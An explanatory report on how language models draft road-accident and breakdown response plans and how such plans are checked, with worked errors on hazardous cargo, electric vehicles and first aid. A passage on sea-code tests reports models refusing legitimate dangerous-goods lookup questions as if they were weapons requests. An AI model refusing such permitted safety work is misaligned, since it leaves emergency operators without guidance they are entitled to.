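# Checking emergency response plans for road accidents and breakdowns written by language models

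## What an emergency plan for a road accident contains, and what it means to check one

A response plan for a road accident is a set of instructions for handling one incident. It covers who goes to the scene, what they do there and in what order, and what the authorities tell the public. Lesser events also need such plans, such as a car broken down in a live lane or a load spilled across the road. In the United States this work is called traffic incident management, which the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) defines as a "planned and coordinated multidisciplinary process" for detecting, responding to and clearing incidents.

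People have usually written these plans from manuals and experience. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to write replies to text input, can now turn a crash report into a list of instructions. The list may read well but still send a crew to the wrong side of a freeway or leave out the ambulance. Checking a plan means looking for such errors before anyone acts on it.

### One crash, from the first call to an open road

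*Chapter 130 Traffic Incident Management* (2025), the incident manual of the California Department of Transportation (Caltrans), divides an incident into six parts: detection, verification, dispatch, response, clearance and normal conditions. In an ordinary case, a car runs into the back of a tractor-trailer on a weekday morning, on a northbound freeway with a posted limit of 65 miles per hour. The car stops in the right lane with its driver hurt, and the truck stops on the shoulder.

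A passing driver may call 911, or the Freeway Service Patrol may come across the wreck. The patrol is a fleet of tow trucks that covers congested urban freeways, mainly at commuting hours. The report goes to an operator in a road control room, who starts the response. The operator then verifies the incident, working out its scope from traffic cameras, the computer-aided dispatch system and staff at the scene, and enters it in a log. Because the crash involves a large truck, the operator also has to ask the California Highway Patrol whether fuel or cargo is leaking.

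The operator then decides which of the road agency's own teams to send. A maintenance crew always goes. A traffic management team goes if the operator expects queues or detours, and a hazardous materials team goes if there is a leak. Caltrans lists seventeen steps for its control rooms, and they don't include sending an ambulance or a fire engine, because those belong to other services. A language model that writes one plan for everyone involved is therefore doing something that no single control room does under this arrangement.

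The first emergency responder to arrive takes command until the highway patrol gets there. The highest-ranking patrol officer then becomes the incident commander, who is in charge of the response at the scene. Before stepping out of the vehicle, the first responder should report as much as possible of the following: the county, route, post mile and direction; the type of incident; the lanes it blocks; the number and type of vehicles; how many people it may affect; any hazards; the resources needed; and the ways in and out. Nearly every later instruction depends on one of these facts. The incident commander sends resources where they will do the most good. Firefighters free anyone trapped in the wreck, and paramedics treat the injured driver and choose the hospital. If the agencies disagree, the senior police officer decides, except on matters of the road itself, which the senior Caltrans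 official decides.

Protecting the scene requires exact distances. An emergency vehicle stops short of the wreck, angled 20 to 30 degrees to the centerline, to shield the people working there and deflect any car that fails to stop. Caltrans suggests a buffer between that vehicle and the wreck of 21 feet for every 10 miles per hour of posted speed, or about 137 feet (42 meters) on this freeway. The vehicle's front bumper should stay at least 2 feet back from the line beside the moving traffic.

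Meanwhile the operator warns approaching drivers through electronic message signs and highway radio. The end of the queue needs particular attention because drivers at full speed meet stopped cars there. Both Caltrans and the highway patrol have the authority to close lanes. Fire crews often close one more lane than the wreck occupies, and Caltrans wants them to move the fire engine and reopen that lane once a queue has developed. The right instruction changes as the incident goes on, so a lane closure that was correct at 8:10 may be wrong by 8:30.

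A tow company removes the car and the debris, but someone must first tell it what class of vehicle to expect. If nobody had been hurt, the drivers would have had to move the vehicles themselves, because California law makes it a misdemeanor to leave them in the way after a crash that damaged only property. Caltrans classes incidents by their expected length (minor ones last under 30 minutes, major ones more than two hours) and aims to clear major incidents in less than 90 minutes. Command stays in place until traffic flows again. The operator then switches off the signs and tells neighboring districts, local agencies and traffic information services that the road is back to normal.

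Caltrans presents its manual as guidance that does not replace professional judgment, and expects responders to assess each incident individually. This complicates checking, because a plan that departs from the manual may contain an error or may suit an unusual scene better than the manual does.

### Why minutes matter

Motor vehicle crashes killed 39,254 people in the United States in 2024 and injured an estimated 2.42 million, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) report *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026). Deaths have been falling. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts the 2025 total at 36,640, and its *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026) gives 7,770 for the first quarter of 2026, about 4 percent below the same quarter of 2025. These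 totals cover all crashes, so they show the scale of demand on emergency services but not how many people a faster or better response would have saved.

Delay also leads to more crashes. A secondary crash is one caused by an earlier incident or by the queue behind it, and the federal definition that Caltrans uses also covers queues in the opposite direction, where drivers slow down to look. The Colorado TIM Program, a state training scheme for responders, warns that the risk of a secondary crash grows with every minute an incident remains unresolved. *State DOTs Support Crash Responder Safety Week*, an article in the state highway officials' association's AASHTO Journal, cites a national figure of four minutes of congestion for every minute that a freeway lane is blocked. That can only be a rule of thumb, since the effect will differ between an empty road at night and a full one at rush hour.

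Responders are among those at risk. Firehouse's *Crash Responder Safety Week Focused on Roadway Safety* cites figures from the Emergency Responder Safety Institute, which counted 45 responders struck and killed by drivers in 2023: 20 tow truck operators, 14 police officers, eight fire and ambulance personnel and three transport department employees. The institute counts 251 such deaths from 2019 to 2023. Over the same five years, vehicles killed more than 2,100 people who were stranded or working at the roadside, including drivers and passengers who had got out of disabled cars, according to Safe Home Alabama's *Slow Down, Move Over Laws*. If the two counts are even roughly comparable, most of the dead were not responders, so a plan's instructions for stranded motorists deserve as much care as its instructions for parking the fire engine.

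Both counts are probably too low. The institute's director of training concedes that its number is incomplete because it depends partly on local press reports. FHWA (2024) found that traditional data systems often miss crashes in which a vehicle hits a responder, and the AAA Foundation (2026) has begun a project to find roadside deaths that crash databases do not link to a disabled vehicle or an earlier incident. A road agency would therefore have trouble telling from official statistics whether better plans were saving lives.

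### Three kinds of plan

The time available to check a plan depends on the kind of plan. Agencies write a standing plan in advance, without a particular crash in mind. The Colorado Department of Transportation's *TIMP Field Guide Template* (2015) is a blank standing plan for a contractor to complete, with a table of the duties of police and the other agencies. Reviewers can take their time with a standing plan because nobody is waiting at the roadside. Each agency can check its own part, and together they can test the whole plan in an exercise. But a mistake they miss will recur at every incident until someone notices it.

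A plan written during an incident is based on a report that is incomplete and still changing, and the reader has minutes at most to check it. By the four-to-one figure, a five-minute review that keeps a freeway lane blocked for five minutes longer adds twenty minutes of congestion. A review does less harm if it doesn't delay the step that everything else is waiting for. For example, an operator can send the ambulance at once and check the lane closures while it is on its way.

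Instructions to the driver of a failing vehicle leave the least time for checking. Someone whose car has just broken down in the middle lane needs to know immediately whether to stay in it, and will act on the answer alone. The traditional solution is to settle the wording beforehand. For example, the Colorado TIM Program offers 911 staff a card that reminds them to ask callers whether they can move a crashed car before responders arrive. Someone could consider that question carefully in advance, and the dispatcher only has to read it out. A language model that writes new advice for each caller loses this advantage, because the driver is the first person to read the advice unless there is another check before it is sent.

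### How far the use of language models has come

Most of the research still consists of trials on old records and simulated roads. In *Large Language Models in Transportation Systems Management and Operations*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) surveyed work released between January 2023 and the end of August 2026 and graded 127 reports by how realistic the testing was. Three described only a design, 26 showed a working system without measuring it against any reference, and 97 measured one offline or in simulation. One described a limited live pilot, and none documented sustained routine operation.

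The pilot tested Traffic-R1, a system that sets traffic signals, and did not involve crash plans. Over six weeks at ten intersections, Traffic-R1 alternated weekly with manual control. Experts approved the routine signal plans and supervised any adjustment for incidents. The developers reported a mean queue of 31.3 with Traffic-R1 and 34.5 under manual control, but did not give the unit. Li and colleagues point out that nobody matched the weeks for traffic demand.

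On incident management, Li and colleagues judge the evidence strongest for classifying past incidents and helping to write structured plans. They warn that researchers often score a generated plan by how closely it matches a reference plan taken from a manual, from experts or from what responders did at the time. A high score does not show that the system helps, which would require evidence of quicker clearance or better dispatch.

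*Large Multimodal Agents for Intelligent Transportation Systems* (Sabir, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers a narrower set of studies, grouped into 42 families and running up to 3 August 2026, on systems that combine a language model or similar model with several kinds of transport data. Seven families concern traffic safety and incident management. Researchers tested six of these offline and one in simulation, but none in real operation. The system closest to a response plan combined a language model with an optimization program, was tested on historical highway incidents and left all action to human operators.

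Sabir and colleagues accept that such systems can interpret events, organize evidence and help analysts, but they judge that the evidence neither shows that acting on the output makes roads safer nor justifies giving the systems authority in an emergency. They write that a separate group of studies, on transport planning and simulation, does not show that a generated plan is feasible, let alone the best available. They also found no study that fully tested how a system deals with missing or conflicting sources and whether the result improved. This gap matters for crashes because two callers may well give different locations.

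Both reviews could have missed systems that control rooms have tried, because they depend on published work and an agency can try out a system without writing a paper about it. Li and colleagues also relied mainly on a single index searched in English, and the searches ended in August 2026. The reviews do show that public evidence for these plans comes almost entirely from desk studies, so the case for trusting a plan has to rest on the checks made before it is used on the road.

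### What a check must answer

For incident coordination, Li and colleagues list four things to verify independently before anyone uses a proposed response: missing critical facts, compliance with procedure, feasibility with the resources at hand, and explicit approval. The list is a good start, but they assume that the location and direction given to the model have already been verified, and they don't include a check for contradictions within the plan. A check should cover these two points as well, and the crash on the northbound freeway provides an example of each item.

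Checking a plan includes checking that its facts are right. If the plan wrongly places the car in the southbound lanes, the ambulance will arrive on the wrong side of a barrier, even if every instruction is sensible.

Checking a plan includes looking for missing actions, because a plan can have all its facts right and still omit the tow truck. A missed action is one that is in the reference plan but not in the generated one. An unnecessary action is the reverse, and it can do harm, for example by tying up the only ambulance nearby.

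An emergency plan should be consistent. If it closes the right lane, it should not also route the fire engine along that lane without providing for access. Nor should the plan change because a caller wrote "lorry" instead of "truck".

Checking a plan means finding out whether it is allowed and whether anyone can carry it out. For example, putting a flagger on the freeway would ordinarily go against the Caltrans manual, while a second tow truck may be allowed but an hour away.

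A single plan may need more than one person's approval, because the incident commander has authority over the response at the scene, while the operator controls the signs and the road agency's crews. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, can make that approval a formality, and an operator who sees a blocked lane on the screen has a strong reason to sign quickly.

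## How language models write response plans, and how wrong instructions get in

*IncidentResponseGPT* (Grigorev, Saleh and colleagues, 2024) describes an early design in enough detail to show where mistakes can enter a response plan. First, a language model condenses an incident manual into a short table of incident types and responses. The system then puts this table and a new accident report into one prompt (the text a model receives), and the model writes the plan.

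### From a handbook to a table

The manual was the *Traffic Incident Management Handbook* by Owens, Armstrong and colleagues (2010), a 116-page guide for American incident managers and responders. The system cuts it into chunks of 6,000 tokens (words or parts of words), or roughly 4,500 English words each. Grigorev and colleagues chose this size because the models of the time could process only a limited amount of text at once.

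Cutting a document at a fixed length ignores the subject, so it can separate passages that belong together. For example, Owens and colleagues explain that a towing company needs to know the type, size and number of axles of a disabled vehicle to send the right equipment. Ten pages later, they say a well-equipped service patrol can move a stalled car or light truck. Anyone dealing with a stalled truck needs both passages, which could easily fall in different chunks. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends cutting at topic boundaries, with an overlap of 10 to 20 percent between neighboring chunks. That would keep a rule with an exception in the next sentence, but not with one ten pages away.

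The system then sends each chunk to ChatGPT with the instruction "summarize as a table." A table cell has room for an action but few conditions. In the finished table, the row for a minor two-car collision on an urban road contains the entry "Quick clearance policy." That phrase covers laws like California's on moving vehicles after a minor crash, but the table omits the limits on these laws. According to Owens and colleagues, the laws apply only if the cars still run and nobody is seriously hurt, and some states restrict them to certain types of highway.

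Language models tend to drop such limits when they summarize scientific texts. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. For medical articles, the odds that a summary contained a broad generalization were nearly five times as high for the models as for human experts. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies made the problem worse. The models varied a good deal, and summaries by the Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts. The size of the effect on current response plans is unknown, because incident manuals differ from scientific texts and the models tested date from early 2025 or before.

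Next, the system asks the model to merge the tables from all the chunks into one. The model is now summarizing its own summaries, without the text of the handbook. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, studied the same method on court documents and books, and warn that repeated merging can amplify invented content. They got more faithful summaries by giving the model passages from the original at each merge. Grigorev and colleagues did not do this.

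The researchers ran the whole cycle four times, once each for decision tables, key points, incident features and response actions, and then combined the results. They had noticed that models were better at extracting separate facts than at pairing situations with actions, because pairing requires reasoning and leaves more room for error. Yet the final table consists of such pairs. The handbook's chapters are arranged by subject, covering running an incident program, working at the scene and communications, so the model had to work out what belongs in the row for a breakdown or an overturned truck. A final request to refine or filter the table could remove a mistake, but also something important.

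The final table has ten rows and rates severity with words such as "low" and "moderate," whereas the handbook, like Caltrans, sorts incidents mainly by how long they last. The table prescribes a temporary lane closure for a low-severity breakdown, although a minor incident needs none under the handbook. This may be right for a vehicle stuck in a live lane, but someone who has only the table can't tell that the closure departs from the handbook, or why.

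A newer model could skip much of this process by reading the whole handbook at once. Ou and Lapata mention one that can reportedly take in two million tokens, far more than the handbook contains. Such a model would avoid the losses from cutting and merging, but it would still have to find the passages that fit the incident.

### A stalled truck on a closed ramp

Grigorev and colleagues print one example in full. On a June afternoon in Liverpool, New York, a stalled truck had closed the entry ramp from 7th North Street to southbound I-81. The accident report does not give the size of the truck, and it mentions no debris or injuries. Two rows of the table could apply:

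| Incident type | Severity | Location | Actions | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle breakdown | Low | Freeway lane | Send an incident response vehicle; close a lane temporarily; warn drivers on message signs | Service patrol vehicle, message signs, cones or barriers |
| Overturned truck | Moderate | Freeway ramp | Close part of the ramp; lower the speed limit; send a tow truck and cleanup crew | Tow trucks, cleanup crew, speed limit signs |

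ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot both picked the row for an overturned truck, probably because that row has a truck on a ramp, while the breakdown row has an unspecified vehicle in a freeway lane. Both plans repeat the row's actions almost unchanged. They close part of the ramp, lower the speed limit, and send a tow truck and a cleanup crew, although ChatGPT's plan sends the crew only if debris is found.

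But the ramp was already closed. A partial closure would let some traffic back in, and nothing in the report suggests that a car could get past the truck. If an operator changed the message signs to match the plan, drivers could end up queuing behind the wreck on a ramp with no other way out. Copilot also labeled the incident "Overturned Truck (Stalled Truck)." If an operator passed on "Overturned Truck," a towing company might send equipment for lifting a truck back onto its wheels. Owens and colleagues point out that not every towing company has such equipment, and that sending the wrong resources wastes time.

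Google Gemini's plan follows the breakdown row, which is the correct one. It sends an incident response vehicle, warns drivers on message signs and closes a lane on the ramp, although the closure was also pointless by then. It does not include a tow truck, because the breakdown row doesn't list one, although the wrong row does. The breakdown row does list a service patrol vehicle, but if the stalled truck was heavy, a patrol equipped for cars and light trucks could not have moved it. Checking whether the model had matched the report to the correct row would not have exposed this fault, because the fault was in the table.

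Grigorev and colleagues call their comparison of the three plans a "brief human assessment." They found that ChatGPT's plan aligned well with the guidelines and that Copilot's followed them closely. They marked Gemini's down slightly because it did not mention cleanup. These guidelines were the table that the model had produced, so a plan that accurately copied the wrong row could still be rated well.

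An operator in a hurry would probably have agreed with the ChatGPT and Copilot plans. Both cover the correct ramp, mention a stalled truck and send a tow truck, which are the details an experienced reader would check first. The two plans are also nearly the same, which looks like independent confirmation even though both products worked from the same table. To notice the problem, the operator would have to compare "partial closure" with the single word "closed" in the accident report, among nearly thirty fields of coordinates, times and weather readings.

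The group also compared plans numerically for ten other incidents. For each one, they prepared a manual plan and turned every plan into a list of ten actions marked yes or no. Each action had a weight based on its impact and the resources it needed. GPT-4's plans came closest on average to the manual plans in total weight. However, a missed action and an unnecessary one can cancel out in the total. For one incident, Gemini 1.5 Pro left out an action from the manual plan and added a different one, yet the two plans' totals were 4.97 and 4.96.

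### Other ways to produce a plan

Condensing a manual in advance is one way to give a model local knowledge. *Large Language Model-Assisted Preparation of Transportation Management Plans* (2026) names two others, retrieval and further training, and notes both can adapt a general model with fairly modest computing power.

Retrieval means looking up passages of a manual or records of past incidents and giving them to the model with the incident report. A program splits the manual into short passages in advance. When a report arrives, the program ranks the passages by how closely they match it in wording or meaning, and adds the top few to the prompt. This gives the model the manual's original wording, including any conditions, and a reader can check the plan against the same passages. For the truck on the ramp, a good search would have found the advice on towing equipment.

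The search can also fail. A passage about an overturned truck on a ramp shares most of its words with a report of a stalled truck, so retrieval could lead to the same mismatch as the table did. If the search misses a passage, the model writes the plan without it, and nothing in the plan shows the reader that the passage exists. Past cases are also risky because the earlier response may have been poor or may have suited a road layout that has since changed.

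*Virtual Traffic Police* (2026) applies retrieval to traffic signals. Its database holds reference material for known kinds of incident, such as a car accident or road maintenance. The model uses what it retrieves to adjust a conventional signal controller, for example by giving blocked lanes a weight of zero so the controller stops serving them.

Further training, often called fine-tuning, changes the model itself. Developers train it on many past incidents paired with the responses, so that it learns the usual patterns. *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (2025) does this for computer security, with logs of past attacks, the actions taken and the reasoning behind them. The training teaches the model how the phases of a response depend on each other, but the model cannot propose actions for newly discovered weaknesses or methods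 of attack. A model trained on road incidents would have the same difficulty with a new type of vehicle or a rebuilt interchange. The operator also has no passage to look up, because the knowledge is spread through the model.

In another design, the language model only translates the incident report and the operator's aims into a precise notation, and a separate planning program works out which crew goes where. The planner can stay within hard limits, such as the number of ambulances on duty, more reliably than a model writing free text. *Automating the loop in traffic incident management on highway* (2025), an Italian study, compares this kind of design with one in which the language model makes the decisions alone.

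The translation is the step most likely to introduce errors. If it puts the crash in the wrong lane, the planner will produce a feasible plan for that lane. Li and colleagues report results from two related tasks. TP-GPT, which turns questions about traffic into database queries, answered 80 percent of 50 test questions flawlessly, compared with 44 percent for GPT-4 Turbo. A query can run without an error and still return a wrong answer. In freight routing, a system called ARS turned written requirements into working programs for 46.8 percent of a set of hard problems, compared with 15.2 percent for a competing method.

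Written rules can also choose the case instead of the language model. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026) does this for cancer guidelines, using a fixed series of questions that leads to one treatment scenario. For a cancer that has spread, the questions cover a particular kind of genetic change first and then progression after earlier treatment. A version for road incidents could check whether the truck is still on its wheels before checking where it is. If the first question was answered correctly, a stalled truck would never be matched to the row for overturned trucks.

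In the 2024 study, Grigorev and colleagues did not compare plans written with and without the handbook table, so it remains unclear how much the table contributed to the plans. In their next study, *Automated Traffic Incident Response Plans using Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Grigorev, Saleh and colleagues, 2025), they gave models the incident directly and left retrieval and condensing guidelines to future work.

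### Types of error

Most errors in a plan fall into eight types, whichever design produced it. The types differ in what a reader needs in order to notice them.

| Error | Road example | What can expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Misread input | The driver is already out of the car, but the plan sends a crew to cut him free. | The incident report |
| Wrong case chosen | A truck has stalled, but the plan treats it as overturned. | The incident report |
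| Invented detail | The plan gives an exit number that no caller mentioned. | The incident report or a map |
| Missed action | A heavy truck blocks a ramp, but the plan includes no tow truck. | A reference plan or an experienced reader |
| Unnecessary action | A cleanup crew goes to a breakdown that left no debris. | The incident report or a reference plan |
| Wrong order | The plan reopens a lane before the tow truck has cleared it. | Often the plan itself |
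| Wrong quantity | One ambulance goes to a crash with five badly injured people. | The incident report or the manual |
| Outdated information | A detour crosses a bridge that closed last week. | A current source |

These errors often occur together. Choosing the wrong case for the truck on the ramp also added an unnecessary cleanup crew to the plan, and a single misread radio code in a dispatch log could change several instructions. Tracing an error to its source therefore helps, because deleting the cleanup crew would have left the partial closure in place.

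Steps in the wrong order are the error a reader is most likely to spot from the plan alone, because two steps may plainly clash. The error can also be subtle, and rules about sequence are hard for models to carry over from a manual. *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model* (2026) used language models to turn British clinical guidelines into formal rules, and had trouble with rules that involved several steps or time conditions. Unnecessary actions are easy to notice when there are many of them, as in the 2024 tests, where Gemini 1.5 Pro often selected every available action. A single extra crew in an otherwise sensible list is much easier to overlook.

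Readers can detect misread inputs, wrongly chosen cases and many invented details only by comparing the plan with the incident report. Invented details were rare in the clinical study, but in one case a general instruction for a CT scan became a "pancreatic protocol CT," probably because that term appeared often in the surrounding text. Similarly, a model writing a road response plan could change "tow truck" to "heavy-duty tow truck" because the nearby pages of the manual deal with large trucks. Both substituted terms are real, so the wording gives the reader no reason to suspect an error.

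Correct formatting is little evidence that a message is accurate. Li and colleagues describe a system that converts highway images into standardized warning messages. The messages nearly always had the right structure, but the system was weak at identifying which lanes were open. A program can easily catch a malformed answer, such as the list of 24 actions GPT-4 once returned when the prompt called for ten, but it needs another source for the state of the road to catch a well-formed message about the wrong lane.

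A plan's text does not show that an action is missing or that information is outdated. Gemini's plan for the ramp leaves out the tow truck but still looks complete, and a detour based on last year's restrictions reads like a current one. The handbook itself shows how old material gets passed on. Owens and colleagues published it in January 2010, but for rules on traffic control they cite the 2003 edition of the national manual, although a 2009 edition exists. The newer edition's chapter on incidents, *Control Of Traffic Through Traffic Incident Management Areas* (2009), warns that large trucks may need a different detour from cars because of bridges, weight limits or low clearances. Those restrictions can change without any change to the manual, so even a model with the latest edition could send a truck toward a bridge it can no longer cross.

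## Instructions where a small error does great harm: hazardous cargo, electric vehicles, injuries and breakdowns

In instructions about hazardous cargo, electric vehicles, injuries or breakdowns, a wrong digit or a missing word can kill someone before anybody notices the error. Many other errors in a response plan waste time or money, but an operator who notices one can still correct it, for example by turning a cleanup crew around or reopening a closed lane.

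### Hazardous cargo

North American responders look up dangerous loads in the *Emergency Response Guidebook* (2024), which the transport departments of Canada, the United States and Mexico developed for the first people to reach the scene. Suppose a tank truck carrying chlorine has overturned and is leaking. A placard or orange panel on the tank shows 1017, the UN number for chlorine. A UN number is a four-digit code for a dangerous substance or group of substances. Responders approach from upwind and read the number from a safe distance, with binoculars if they have them. The shipping papers in the cab list the same number and the name and quantity of the cargo.

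The guidebook's index lists 1017 as chlorine and refers responders to guide 124, one of 62 guides that cover hazards, protective clothing, firefighting and first aid. Green highlighting marks substances that are toxic to inhale or that give off toxic gas in water. For these, responders look up two distances in separate tables. The isolation distance is a radius around the spill. Anyone who stays inside it needs protective clothing and breathing apparatus, and responders should consider evacuating everyone else from it. The protective distance runs downwind, and responders may evacuate the people within it or tell them to shelter indoors.

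For a large chlorine spill from a tank truck, the isolation distance is 600 meters (2,000 feet). The protective distance depends on the wind and the time of day, because vapor disperses less in calm night air. If the plan gives the number as 1018, it leads to a refrigerant gas called R-22 and to much shorter distances:

| Large spill, no fire | Chlorine (1017) | R-22 (1018) |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation in all directions | 600 m | 100 m |
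| Downwind, windy day | 2.5 km | 500 m |
| Downwind, still night | 6.4 km | 500 m |

A police officer who followed the wrong plan would set up a cordon 100 meters from the truck, where the chlorine could be lethal downwind. People living 2 kilometers downwind would get no warning. The plan would look normal because both substances are gases and 100 meters is the correct isolation distance for many spills. UN numbers also have no check digit, so a program cannot detect a misreading from the number alone. Comparing the number with the name on the shipping papers would expose the mistake, if someone can reach the papers safely.

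Some wrong digits in a UN number are more dangerous than others, so a model that gets 99 percent of digits right could still make a serious mistake. Confusing diesel (1202) with gasoline (1203) matters less because both fall under guide 128. But swapping the last two digits of gasoline's number gives 1230, which is methanol, a toxic liquid that burns with an invisible flame. Liquefied petroleum gas is 1075, while 1076 is phosgene, a highly poisonous gas.

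Even when the number is right, the correct instruction depends on conditions at the scene. For R-22, the isolation distance rises from 100 to 800 meters if the tank is on fire. Trichlorosilane gives off hydrogen chloride when it spills into water, and the guidebook warns against using water on fires involving such materials. If a truck carries several dangerous materials, the guidebook's usual lookup chart does not apply, and responders should call an emergency response agency for advice. A language model could easily blend two guides into one fluent instruction that suits neither load.

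The correct answers also change between editions of the Emergency Response Guidebook (ERG). Transport Canada's *Summary of changes from ERG2020 to ERG2024* lists 19 materials that moved to a different guide, and PHMSA, the US regulator of hazardous materials transport, notes that the distances also changed in the new edition. A model trained on both editions may be as likely to give an old distance as a current one.

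*ChEmREF* (Surana, Ye and Swayamdipta, 2025) tested how often models get this right from memory. It put 2,400 questions about 100 chemicals to six models without giving them the guidebook. Another model compared each answer with the guidebook and gave it full marks, half marks or none. GPT-4o scored highest, with 52.7 percent, and Phi-4 scored lowest, with 25.2 percent. All six models date from 2024 or earlier.

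Many of the faults were omissions. The models gave a value of the right kind in only 20 percent of the cases where the guidebook gives a distance, a time or another quantity. GPT-4o's answer about a sodium superoxide fire correctly included a warning against using water but left out the risk that heated containers may explode. It also included unrequested advice on protective equipment and communications, which an operator would have to read through to find the distance.

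A wrong number can do direct harm. Surana and colleagues measured how far the models' answers were from the correct value when the models did give a value. GPT-4o's error averaged 2.0 times the correct value. The error for ChemLLM, a model specialized in chemistry, averaged 120 times the correct value, and its answers tended to be far too high.

These averages are a poor measure of the more dangerous mistake, which is a distance that is too short. An answer of 100 meters for the chlorine truck would have an error of only 0.83, and even an answer of zero would have an error of only 1. An answer of 1,800 meters would have an error of 2, although it would mainly close more of the town than necessary. A model could therefore have a low average error and still regularly put people too close to the gas.

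Newer models recall much more. *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (Thomas, Shum and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in April and May 2026 on the rules for carrying dangerous goods by sea. These rules use the same UN numbers as the guidebook but not its distances, so the test measures how well models recall this type of table, not how they would handle a road spill. On 485 lookup questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89.6 percent, Claude Opus 4.7 83.7 percent and GPT-5.5 82.9 percent. The study ran each question once per configuration, so small differences between models may be chance.

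The mistakes were concentrated in the columns that matter most for safety. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the main hazard class correctly every time but scored only 51.5 percent on stowage codes, which set conditions such as keeping a substance away from heat or living quarters. All the models together averaged 50.6 percent on the column that points to emergency instructions for fires and spills, which is the sea code's nearest equivalent to a guide number.

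Web search raised accuracy on the lookup questions from 32.2 to 81.9 percent for GPT-5.4 Mini and from 67.9 to 87.8 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but only from 63.7 to 69.3 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Even the best of the three still got about one answer in eight wrong. An ordinary database query returns the correct row every time, provided the number is correct and the table is up to date.

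An operator could not reliably check the advice by asking the model for its source. When Thomas and colleagues asked models which section of the code contained an answer, the best one scored 36.8 percent, so the operator would often look in the wrong section. GPT-5.5 also refused to answer a question about nitroglycerin, and both Claude models refused questions about toxic inhalation and pathogens, presumably because the questions resembled requests for help with a weapon. During a spill, a refusal also leaves the operator without guidance, though the operator can at least see that it is missing.

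### Electric and hybrid vehicles

Crews treat a crashed electric car according to its make, model and year. Manufacturers publish diagrams called rescue sheets, which show the battery, high-voltage cables, airbags and safe places to cut. Under the *Emergency Response Guidebook*, crews use the manufacturer's emergency guide to identify the high- and medium-voltage cables, which they must not cut. Most electric vehicles have a low-voltage wire loop that crews can cut to disconnect the high-voltage system from the rest of the car. If it is safe, they also disconnect the 12-volt battery as the manufacturer directs.

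A plausible but wrong instruction is "Cut the high-voltage cable to isolate the battery." Its purpose and vocabulary are right, but a firefighter who followed it could be electrocuted. A subtler error would be to give the location of the cut loop on last year's model. The crew would then search in the wrong place while someone was still trapped, or cut something else. Even after a successful disconnection, the battery still holds energy, so the car remains a fire risk.

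Battery fires need different treatment from most car fires. The chemical reaction inside a damaged battery, called thermal runaway, can spread from one part of the battery to the next without an outside flame. Water spray cools the battery and slows the release of toxic gas but does not stop the reaction. Carbon dioxide and dry chemical extinguishers can trap the heat and may produce a misleadingly low temperature reading. A plan that recommended them, as it might for a small gasoline fire, could lead a crew to believe the battery was cooling when it was not.

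In the guidebook, guide 147 applies to hybrid vehicles with lithium-ion or sodium-ion batteries, while guide 138, which covers substances that react with water, applies to sodium batteries. Sodium batteries are rare in cars, but a model that shortened "sodium-ion" to "sodium" would send the crew to the wrong guide and could reverse the advice on water.

An electric car's battery can catch fire again days after a crash. When a Tesla crashed in Mountain View, California, in 2018, its battery reignited in an impound lot five days later, according to the National Transportation Safety Board. An instruction to tow a burned car to the nearest garage and park it inside might seem sensible to everyone at the scene, but the battery could reignite later that week and burn down the garage. A safer plan includes telling the tow company what kind of battery the car has and storing the car outdoors, well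 away from buildings and other vehicles.

Surana et al. and Thomas et al. tested knowledge of chemicals and shipping rules, so their scores don't show how well language models would handle rescue sheets. The models might do better because manufacturers publish their guides openly, whereas the sea code is sold commercially. But they might do worse because many vehicles are similar and the layout may change from one year to the next. An agency would have to test a language model on the vehicles in its own area, and count answers that name the wrong cable separately from those that leave out a step.

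Automated vehicles raise a similar problem, because responders need to recognize them and know how to keep them from moving. The US Department of Transportation's *Develop a List of Critical Data for Traffic Incident Management* (2024) calls for standardized vehicle design and data so that responders can quickly identify these vehicles and deal with them. It contains no shutdown procedure, so a plan has to take one from the manufacturer. If none is available, the plan should leave that step visibly blank and give a number to call.

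### Injured people

Standard first-aid advice is to leave a crash victim where they are, because moving them could make a spinal injury worse, unless they are in immediate danger from something like fire, oncoming traffic or toxic gas. An instruction to move the driver to the shoulder and wait for the ambulance may therefore save someone in a burning car, but it could paralyze a driver with a spinal injury who was in no immediate danger. If the caller mentions smoke and the model's plan doesn't account for it, an instruction to keep the driver still could be fatal.

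A rescuer may also become a second victim. The guidebook advises weighing any rescue against the risk of becoming "part of the problem" and entering only with appropriate protective gear. A plan that tells a bystander to pull the driver clear is wrong if the truck is leaking chlorine, however urgent the driver's injuries are.

For heavy bleeding, the first step is firm, direct pressure on the wound. If this does not control bleeding from an arm or leg, a tourniquet may be necessary. A plausible error is an instruction to lift the dressing every minute to check whether the bleeding has stopped, which releases the pressure and can disturb the clot. If glass or metal is stuck in the wound, the bystander should leave it in place and press around it.

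Someone who is unresponsive and not breathing normally needs cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), with chest compressions at 100 to 120 a minute. Occasional gasps are not normal breathing. An instruction to place the person on their side "if they are still breathing" could lead a bystander to mistake gasps for breathing and delay compressions. The brain can suffer permanent damage within minutes, so an omission here can do as much harm as a wrong action.

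First aid for skin injuries can depend on a short exception. For many flammable liquids, the guidebook advises cooling burned skin immediately with cold water for as long as possible, without removing clothing that sticks to it. But if a liquefied gas has frozen the skin, only medical personnel should try to thaw it. A plan that shortened both rules to "rinse the affected skin and remove clothing" would be wrong for both injuries.

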